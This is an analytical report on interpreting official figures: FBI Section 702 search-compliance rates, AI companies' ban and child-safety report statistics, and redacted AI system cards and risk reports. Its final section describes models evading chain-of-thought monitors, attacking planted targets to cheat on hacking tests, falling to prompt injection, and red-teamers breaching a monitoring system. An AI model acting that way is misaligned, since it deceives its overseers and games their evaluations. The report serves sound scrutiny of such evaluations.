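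The fall from millions is therefore almost certainly real, but the fall from 57,000 to 5,500 may be partly due to uncounted searches. If agents used the filter equally often in both years, counting those searches would leave the absolute drop unchanged and make only the percentage drop smaller. The trend would be more misleading if agents switched to the filter because formal searches had become so laborious. No evidence has emerged that they did, but there would be no such evidence without records of filter use.

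The government and its defenders emphasise different numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a staff report on Section 702 in 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a blog post in favour of renewing the law, the Board found that the FBI had implemented all the new rules and followed them 98.5 percent of the time. The Board inferred from the falling totals that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, though it shared the worry that agents now avoid some proper ones. It also reported that the system now records and restricts use of the filter.

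These findings fit with the Inspector General's. The Justice Department's lawyers found 127 violations among the 9,089 labelled searches they reviewed, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Only 68 searches failed the legal standard itself, which requires a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence. Of these, 37 were typing errors, and in 13 the agent had failed to narrow the search properly. In the other 18, the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search. This is a large improvement, since earlier violations included searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests.

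The lawyers also looked for searches that agents had wrongly labelled as foreign. They checked about 11,000 searches with that label and found that 66, or 0.6 percent, involved Americans. One person working from outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them. If 0.6 percent is typical, every 100,000 searches labelled as foreign would include about 600 that belong in the count of U.S. person queries. This check is useful because it covers searches that the FBI itself had not flagged. But it covers only searches that the system recorded, so the lawyers could have examined every record without finding any use of the filter.

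The old filter was available for most of the year that the 98.6 percent covers. Suppose agents used it to search for Americans 1,000 times in that period, each time without approval. The published rate would still be 98.6 percent, but the actual rate would be 89 percent (8,962 compliant searches out of 10,089). With 9,000 such searches, the published rate would again be 98.6 percent and the actual rate about 50 percent.

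Reviewing more of the recorded searches would not solve this, because they are not a fair sample of all searches. The screen that records a search also prompts the agent for a justification and the name of the approving lawyer, which makes recorded searches more likely to comply. The compliance rate would look the same whether there were no unrecorded searches or thousands, so R in the detection test is close to 1 for a reader worried about unrecorded searches.

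The results are better if we consider only whether agents had good reason to search. If 900 out of 1,000 filter searches met the legal standard, the share of all searches that met it would fall only from 99.3 to 98.3 percent. The Division's view that most filter searches probably qualified makes that assumption plausible, but this view is a judgement about how the tool works, and no one has checked it against actual searches.

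### The March 2026 opinion

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued another opinion on search filters, which the government has kept secret. The public knows about it from press reports and senators. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on Wired and the New York Times, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approvals and records. It found that narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search of that person. It ordered the government to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of surveillance. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, and no outcome is public.

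The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing for Congress, adds that the ruling reportedly concerned a second, similar FBI filter and comparable tools at the NSA and the CIA. If so, all three agencies' totals for 2025 are incomplete. The claim rests on press accounts of a document that outsiders cannot read, so it is less certain than the Inspector General's findings on the first filter.

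Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet crediting the FBI with 98.9 percent compliance. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's objections. Laperruque (2026) recounts in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that FBI Director Kash Patel later told Congress the bureau's queries were "over 99 percent compliant". Laperruque accuses the government of breaking the law to hide the court's opinion. The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the opinion or publish a summary. In a letter of 26 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded that the government release it and explain the delay.

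Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues under the court's existing orders, which run out on 17 March 2027. The House had voted in April to renew the law until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that by late November some senators wanted to attach a renewal to the yearly defence bill, which reform groups opposed because it would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants.

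## What do AI developers' counts of banned accounts and abuse reports measure?

The FBI's totals left out searches that its systems never recorded. AI developers' enforcement statistics have a similar but wider gap, because a developer can count only the abuse it notices and acts on.

### What the companies publish

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared 30 AI developers' rules for how their models may be used and found 127 different prohibitions, including bans on harassment and plagiarism. Anthropic's rules contained 69 of these and OpenAI's 46. Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their rules.

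Anthropic now publishes a half-yearly total of banned accounts but doesn't break it down by type of violation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't include a total of banned accounts. Both companies publish the number of reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the U.S. clearinghouse to which companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. Both publish figures on moderation in the European Union because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to.

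The larger technology companies often don't report AI separately from the rest of their business. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, Google publishes the number of its reports to NCMEC but not the share that concerns AI. The tables of government orders in Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 have columns for Search, Maps and YouTube but none for the chatbot Gemini. Meta told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports in one quarter, a total for the whole company. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, answered the same inquiry by describing improvements to its reports, such as adding IP addresses that help police locate users.

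| Developer | Measure | Unit | Period | Breakdown by reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans | Account | January–June 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | Child-safety reports | Report | January–June 2026 | Known images, new images, other exploitation |
| Anthropic | EU moderation | Action | May–December 2025 | Type of violation |
| OpenAI | Child-safety reports | Report and piece of content | January–June 2026 | None |
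| OpenAI | EU moderation | Action | January–December 2025 | Type of violation |
| Google | EU government orders | Order | January–June 2025 | Type of illegal content, without a Gemini column |
| Meta | Child-safety reports | Report | One quarter | AI products not separated |

### Violators, detection and accounts

Three quantities determine how many abusers' accounts a company bans:

accounts banned = violators × share detected × accounts per violator

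A company can report the same number of banned accounts whether many or few fraudsters remain. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for fraud, each with one account, and the company catches 10 percent of them. It bans 1,000 accounts, and 9,000 fraudsters remain. If there were 1,250 fraudsters with one account each and the company caught 80 percent, it would also ban 1,000 accounts, but 250 fraudsters would remain. If there were 250 fraudsters with five accounts each and the company caught 80 percent, it would again ban 1,000 accounts, and 50 fraudsters would remain.

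The number of banned accounts can rise while abuse falls. If the number of fraudsters falls from 10,000 to 5,000 and the share the company catches rises from 10 percent to 80 percent, its bans rise from 1,000 to 4,000. A reader who took bans as a measure of abuse would think that fraud had quadrupled, although the number of fraudsters had halved.

The share of violations detected is the hardest of the three to find out, even for the company, because it depends on how many violations the company missed. For some traffic, the share can be close to zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. With the filters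 off, Anthropic could have learned very little from a lack of bans for such requests.

The equation also leaves out mistaken bans. A company that bans 1,000 accounts may have banned 100 of them wrongly, and only figures on appeals give outsiders any idea of how often this happens.

### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic has published four half-yearly totals, starting with the second half of 2024. The last two rows of this table are calculated from its rounded figures.

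| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The jump in 2026 may come from more abuse, more users, stricter detection or the same people opening more accounts. If Anthropic closed a spammer's account every day and the spammer opened a new one each time, that one person could add about 180 to the total in six months.

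What counts as a banned account may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic named only its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses, as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, it had added its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its policy on supported countries. The total can therefore include people banned only for using Claude in an unsupported country, as well as people banned for seeking help with a cyberattack.

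The longer list can't by itself explain the jump, because it was already on the page that reported 1.45 million bans for late 2025. It might explain some of the earlier rise from 690,000, if Anthropic had previously left out bans on the other grounds. But Anthropic may have counted those bans from the start and only mentioned them later. Anthropic may also have begun to enforce its rule on countries much more strictly in 2026, which would have changed the mix of bans greatly without changing the list.

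Anthropic doesn't define an account either. A firm with 50 employees on one subscription could count as one account or as 50. The page lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible penalties, but Anthropic doesn't specify which count as bans. If a two-week suspension counts, some of the 11.4 million users may have regained access.

The appeals offer a little evidence about why bans increased. Anthropic banned almost ten million more accounts than in the previous half-year and received 346,000 more appeals, or 3.5 for every 100 additional bans, which is close to the usual rate. If nearly all of the additional accounts had belonged to bots, the rate should have fallen sharply, because a spammer with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. A fair number of the additional bans therefore probably affected real users, unless spammers have automated their appeals too.

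The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to 11 percent. Anthropic may have banned more users by mistake, for instance because a new detection system flagged harmless ones. Its reviewers may have become more lenient, or the bans may have been easier to contest. For example, a user can show that she lives in a supported country more easily than she can prove that a suspicious conversation was innocent.

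The number of reversed bans is still the most useful figure for a reader worried about wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. If the users who didn't appeal had equally good cases, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. The real number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal. It is probably also above 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will have opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

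### Reports of child abuse material

Child-safety reports seem easier to interpret than bans, because they all concern one kind of abuse. Companies find most known images by *hash matching*, in which software computes a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the codes of images that experts have identified as child abuse. Hash matching can't find new material, so companies also use classifiers, programs trained to recognise it.

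In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC and Anthropic sent 15,079. These totals do not show that OpenAI's users are more likely to misuse its products, because neither company reports its total relative to its number of users or uploads. OpenAI's figures also include requests for abuse material as well as uploads. The products differ too, and a company that searched less thoroughly would send fewer reports.

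The growth in OpenAI's reporting looks very different depending on the unit counted. The number of abuse reports it filed rose 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 a year later, while the number of pieces of content in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report contained more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so OpenAI had apparently begun to file separate reports for items it used to combine, which readers could not have known from the number of reports alone.

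OpenAI explains its counting rules better than most AI developers. It may send several reports about one user, or about one image that appears in different accounts, and it counts follow-up reports on serious cases separately. Neither of its totals is therefore a count of offenders or of different images.

Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting "reports" in the first half of 2026. It reported 421 pieces of content for the second half of 2024, 613 for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half, then 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026. The apparent tripling may therefore overstate or understate the increase in content, depending on how many pieces each report contained.

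Better detection probably accounts for part of the longer rise. In 2025 Anthropic at first mentioned only hash matching, but by January 2026 it was also using classifiers. Most of the reports in the latest total still came from hash matching, which produced 12,614. Classifiers for new images produced 2,018, and another 193 reports concerned other exploitation, such as grooming.

These three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could be follow-up reports, reports that fit no category, or an error. The gap is less than 2 percent of the total and unlikely to hide anything important, but readers can spot it only because Anthropic published the categories. OpenAI's page has no categories, so readers can't check it in this way.

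The counts also don't cover all use of a developer's models. Anthropic says it scans uploads on its "first-party" services, meaning its own products. Developers can also offer models through Amazon's Bedrock service, where Amazon does the scanning and reports the matches. Abuse of one developer's model can therefore be counted in another company's total.

### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon. The article's headline mistakenly announced a flood of AI-generated images of child abuse. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts how the mistake spread to other news reports and to the press release for a Senate bill.

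Amazon scanned data it had collected, mostly from outside sources, to train its models, and reported the files that matched known abuse images, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon removed the files before training. None of its reports concerned AI-generated images. The files were presumably photographs and videos of real children, many of them perhaps years old.

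The confusion arose from a box on NCMEC's reporting form labelled "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical instructions, the box meant that a file was believed to be AI-generated. But Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had learned from interviews that a company might tick it for an image that a model had produced, a user's written request or an old photograph in training data. NCMEC then published the total number of ticks.

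Even Bloomberg's correction overstated what the figures showed. Amazon had told the journalists that it used an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false positives. Matching software can accept files that resemble a known image in order to catch cropped copies, but a looser threshold also lets in more innocent pictures. In its report for 2025, Amazon wrote that human review had confirmed abuse material in only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports about training data. It retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 percent.

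Despite its many false reports, the software was right about nearly all the files it scanned. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If the number was two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800. Abuse material was so much rarer than harmless material that even this low error rate produced 250 false reports for each true one. Any developer that searches a huge number of conversations for something rare has the same problem, so its total of automatic flags may consist almost entirely of mistakes.

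NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) finally broke the yearly total down. Of 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, Amazon's AI division had sent 1.1 million. NCMEC divided the rest as follows:

| AI-related reports in 2025, without Amazon's AI division | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse images with AI tools, without written prompts | over 145,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but too little information to tell how | over 133,000 |
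| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploads and prompts | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | over 3,000 |

The categories add up to about 330,000, so the breakdown omits roughly 70,000 reports. The category closest to the headline's description, users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images, accounts for less than half a percent of the 1.5 million.

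NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, or who generated or tried to generate it. Most of these reports are about users who altered existing images. The problem is large, though smaller than the original total suggested, and Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that such reports were "very low-volume" now looks too optimistic.

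Readers worried about AI-generated images could learn almost nothing from the total of 485,000 reports, because Amazon's scans would have added hundreds of thousands whether such images were common or rare. The breakdown is far more informative, but it still leaves wide uncertainty because NCMEC couldn't classify 133,000 of the reports.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernising the form but that a better form would help only if companies filled it in. Amazon's reports had not even included the file or its hash. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, NCMEC objected that companies across the industry "tout the number of reports" while millions of those reports lack basic information.

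NCMEC also publishes a more useful measure. It named 12 companies for which more than half of the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to determine where the offence took place. They included Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app. A company can't improve its result by sending more reports of the same quality. NCMEC said that Amazon and xAI had improved markedly by early 2026. A later letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee reported progress at all eight companies that the committee's chairman had questioned.

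### Case reports

Some developers also publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe selected cases of misuse in detail. By January 2026, Anthropic's page listed three such reports. Two covered various kinds of misuse, and the other described what Anthropic called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It released another in September 2026.

Unlike the ban totals, these reports describe what someone tried to do with the model and how the company stopped it. The totals would not have revealed the espionage campaign. Anthropic rounded its figure for late 2025 to the nearest 10,000, so even if the spies had used 100 accounts, closing them would probably not have changed the published number.

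Case reports don't show how common misuse is. A company that describes ten cases may have found ten or 500, and it may have missed thousands. If it describes 20 the following year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. If a report contains no cases of a certain kind, the company may have found none, looked for none or decided not to publish what it found.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse happens, but it is weak evidence about whether that misuse is spreading. A company that wants to appear vigilant also has some reason to choose cases in which its defences worked.

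### The European templates

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the breakdown that the ban totals lack. Services must publish yearly figures in standard templates, which divide moderation actions by type of violation, method of detection and penalty. The templates also cover user complaints and government orders.

The templates leave out much of what AI developers do. The figures in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. They include web addresses that Anthropic directed its outside search provider to block. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists a wider range of services, including ChatGPT, its search function and the first version of the video generator Sora, but only for users in the EU.

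The way developers count actions can also mislead readers. If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the user's account, it counts two actions. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said it checks content against its own terms before it considers the law, so everything it removed on its own initiative counted as a breach of its terms, including plainly illegal material.

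OpenAI's figures on how quickly it handles reports have a similar problem. For each broad category of violation, it publishes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of one hour, and the only other had three reports with a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours, even though the median for all 1,003 reports would be about one hour.

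The law requires services to publish their number of users, which could serve as a denominator. Travel Tomorrow quotes OpenAI's figure of about 120.4 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to September 2025. But this figure covers only search, while the moderation figures cover several other services, so dividing one by the other would not give the rate for any actual product.

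Outsiders can test one part of these reports, the handling of users' complaints, by sending complaints themselves. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They had two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and sent 20 reports of harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered only one. The test was small, and a missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report. But CCDH knew how many reports it had sent, while readers of OpenAI's totals can't know how many other people sent.

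### Why companies publish so little

Anthropic says that the EU's format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. This complaint is reasonable because lawmakers designed the Digital Services Act largely for platforms where users post things for others to see, while most chatbot conversations are private, with no post to take down. It is a less convincing reason for not breaking down the total number of bans, since Anthropic could choose categories that suit its product.

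OpenAI rightly warns that differences between services, and changes in products or methods, can make figures hard to compare. The jump in its own number of reports per piece of content is an example. Publishing less detail makes comparison even harder, but a company can deal with the problem by describing what changed, as ODNI does for some of its surveillance figures.

Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that, because of how it obtained its training data, it didn't have the details that would make its reports useful to investigators. In a later report, Amazon said it had given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material and would include such information in future where available. Amazon could evidently find out more than it had told Bloomberg, at least for the few thousand confirmed files once it had identified them.

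Companies may also fear that details would help abusers, but a fraudster could learn little from a twice-yearly division of 11.4 million bans into spam, unsupported countries and harmful use, because the totals are so large. Weekly figures on bans by detection method would be riskier, because they might show him which of his tricks had stopped working.

The fear of embarrassment, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2023, is better founded. When Amazon searched its training data and reported what it found, much of the public concluded that its models were producing child abuse images. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and no bad headlines. But publishing more would have helped Amazon. Pfefferkorn points out that a few sentences at the start, explaining that the reports were automatic matches from training data and probably included many false positives, would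 have prevented the misunderstanding.

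## What can a reader check in a redacted system card or risk report?

Counts of banned accounts concern a company's users, so outsiders depend mainly on system cards and risk reports for evidence about its models. Developers write these documents about their own products and decide what to remove before publication. A careful reader can often check the reasoning in them, but can rarely tell how hard a test was or whether an unfavourable result is missing.

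### What the documents contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven findings about the model, which the company released on 3 September. It then covers training data, controls inside the company, harmful requests, medical answers, factual errors and alignment, which here means whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do. It also reports tests of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, covers a similar range of topics. It begins with tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for what safeguards its models need.

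Both companies include unfavorable results. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. Readers can give such admissions a lot of weight, because a company has little reason to publish them unless they are true.

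A risk report is an extended argument, usually about several models. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, and a reader can test some of the logic without any secret data. The third claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. It says that two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

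Four modest reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, this would weaken the evidence from its tests of the current models, and probably the evidence from earlier models, which Anthropic presumably judged partly by tests.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra is "better aligned"

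OpenAI says in its summary that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Part of the evidence is a simulation of how Astra would behave in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI used more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal Codex traffic and labelled the runs for misaligned behaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval. It judged the runs from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags at severity 3 or above, which OpenAI described in the summary as "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior".

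To test that sentence, an outsider would first need the number of flags. If Sol received 30 and Astra 14, Astra received 53 percent fewer, but with such small numbers the true reduction could be anywhere from about 12 to 75 percent. If Sol received 3,000 and Astra 1,400, the true reduction would be between about 50 and 56 percent. There could be few flags even across 54,000 tasks, because OpenAI says misaligned behaviour was very rare. The outsider would also need the results at each level of severity, since a fall at level 3 could hide a rise at the levels above it.

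Flags, like bans, also depend on detection, which is a harder problem. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the labelling were half as likely to catch a misaligned action by Astra as one by Sol, the 53 percent drop in flags would mean only a 6 percent drop in misaligned actions (0.47 ÷ 0.5 = 0.94). This assumption is pessimistic, because OpenAI found evasion largely in tests where it instructed the model to evade its monitors. But a reader can't rule it out without knowing how often the labelling misses each model's misaligned actions.

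*Updates* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives some reason for caution. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI may have labelled the simulation with a different system, but the task was similar.

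Astra also did better on other tests in the card that depend less on the chain of thought. OpenAI measured how often models in simulated workplaces caused unintended outcomes, such as leaking data or making unauthorised purchases. The rate was 18.8 percent for Sol and 3.4 percent for Astra. When OpenAI gave the models its policy on asking users for confirmation, as it does by default, the rates were 8.0 and 3.0 percent. Because OpenAI published both sets of figures, a reader can see that the improvement for ordinary users is smaller than in the first comparison.

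OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat. It gave them very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system. A well-aligned model should leave that target alone. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

A zero is more reassuring when it comes from more runs. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95 percent confidence), so 30 clean runs would be compatible with a rate of 10 percent. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2 percent of cases in this test. That implies at least 400 cases, since even one case would be a larger share of a smaller number. If the same runs produced both figures, Astra's true rate of attacks on these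 exercises is probably below 1 percent. However, repeated runs of the same few exercises are not fully independent, and OpenAI warns that the test provides little evidence about other tasks.

How hard testers try matters as much as how many trials they run. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent follows them. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent of the time against Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so repetition isn't the only reason for the gap, but a reader who saw only the first figure would think Astra almost impossible to fool.

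OpenAI added some of the card's most useful warnings after the launch. According to the change log, it revised the alignment section on 9 September, six days after release, to expand on the limits of the tests, including that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI also writes in the body of the card that the Codex simulation is more useful as a signal about risk inside the company than as a measure of safety for customers, whose tasks differ. In the summary, OpenAI describes the tasks as internal but leaves out that warning.

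### How Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 has not doubled its pace

One danger Anthropic tracks is that AI could take over AI research and speed it up faster than people can manage. The company concludes that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It adds that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI.

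An outsider would need to know the measures, how long a speed-up must last to count as sustained, and how Anthropic decides how much of it is due to AI. The last could decide the result. Suppose a company now works 2.5 times as fast as before. If its managers credit AI with 60 percent of the gain, the acceleration due to AI is 1.9 times, just under the threshold, but at 70 percent it is 2.05 times, just over. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated AI research in August, so anyone comparing the Opus 5.5 card with older ones needs both versions.

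Anthropic supports its conclusion by stating that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR (2026), one of the external testers, had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR called its evaluation preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

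So the word "consistent" is accurate, but it is a weak claim. Five tasks could show that a model is clearly able, or clearly unable, to do hard research, but they could not measure how fast Anthropic's staff work.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has even fewer qualifications. Anthropic writes that METR and others tested the model before release, and in the next sentence that it did better than any earlier model on the company's main alignment test. METR states that its summary does not attempt to check the model's alignment, but a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that METR had checked it.

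### Three ways to leave something out

Suppose a developer runs 12 safety tests and its model fails two of them. With a *marked redaction*, the developer publishes the ten passing results and a note that it has removed two. With a *summary in place of data*, it writes that the model did well on most tests. With a *silent omission*, it publishes the ten passing results and doesn't mention the other two tests. A reader of that last report cannot distinguish this developer from one that ran ten tests and passed them all, so R in the detection test is 1.

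Marked redactions at least show readers where to ask questions. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic refers to one system only as "Model 2", presumably because it is unreleased. Readers can tell that the model exists and that the report's argument covers it, even though they can't identify it.

Anthropic's conclusion on biological weapons shows what a summary can leave out. The company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (level CB-1) but not with new ones (CB-2). It explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. A reader can't tell from "several" whether Opus 5.5 overcame the other weaknesses, or how many it would have to overcome to reach CB-2.

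Any doubt about the earlier model also applies to a judgement based on comparison with it. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, but does not repeat that qualification in its summary for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. Anthropic applies this test in the Opus 5.5 card, arguing that the model's failures limit its ability to replace such experts. A reader who missed the August change could not tell from this argument that Anthropic had once defined the danger more broadly.

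Readers can find a silent omission only if they have something to compare the document with, such as an earlier edition, a checklist or a second source. ODNI's omission of the FBI's unrecorded searches became known through a court opinion. OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card on 9 September "to reduce confusion" and recorded the removal in its change log. Without the log, only someone who had kept the first version would have noticed.

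### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact documents it publishes under the law's transparency section when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

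The duty to keep the full text helps make the rule enforceable. This provision gives the public no right to read that text, but the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations of the law, and an investigator could later compare the full and published versions. If a company had redacted a dangerous result as a "trade secret", the result would still be in the copy it had to keep.

The rule does much less about the other two kinds of omission. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. Leaving a failed test out of a summary is arguably not a redaction, so the developer would not have to describe or justify it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a summary that reports only the good results. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable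 under the circumstances.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Much of the Astra card, including the tests on medical answers and teenage users, goes beyond what the law requires. The redaction rule may not apply at all to a risk report that a company publishes only under its own policy.

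### What outside reviewers saw

METR has read fuller versions of several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a 2025 pilot report on *sabotage*, harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions and got further evidence in writing and in conversation, including an interview with an employee. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found the redactions justified. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions, and Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had sped up some changes in its practices.

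For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria:

- the general nature and scope of what Anthropic removed
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons
- whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency
- whether the missing material was important enough to matter

METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

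A reviewer with full access can also disagree with a report's argument. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was low. METR (2026) concluded in an updated review that the section did not adequately support this claim. The public could not have learned this from a finding on the redactions alone, because an argument can be weak even when nothing is missing from it.

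METR's reviews are limited because they rely partly on what Anthropic's staff told METR, and an outsider who asks questions learns less than one who can search the company's records. METR tries to mark which of its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, and readers have to take those conclusions on trust. Readers also need to check which version METR read. When METR (2026) released its reviews of the February section, it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match, so the updated review discussed changes that the public could not yet see.

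Some of METR's publications have also needed a company's consent. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR had redacted its earlier report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the report left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a publication "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

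### The comparison with redacted court opinions

The surveillance court's opinions reach the public in a similar way. Judges write them, the government blacks out what it considers secret, and ODNI releases the rest. The government says it does not use redactions to hide violations, and a presidential order forbids officials from classifying information for that purpose.

ODNI released the opinion that revealed the FBI's unrecorded searches. An agency determined to hide violations would have blacked them out. But the government is still withholding the entire March 2026 opinion on search filters, even though the legal deadline for releasing it has passed.

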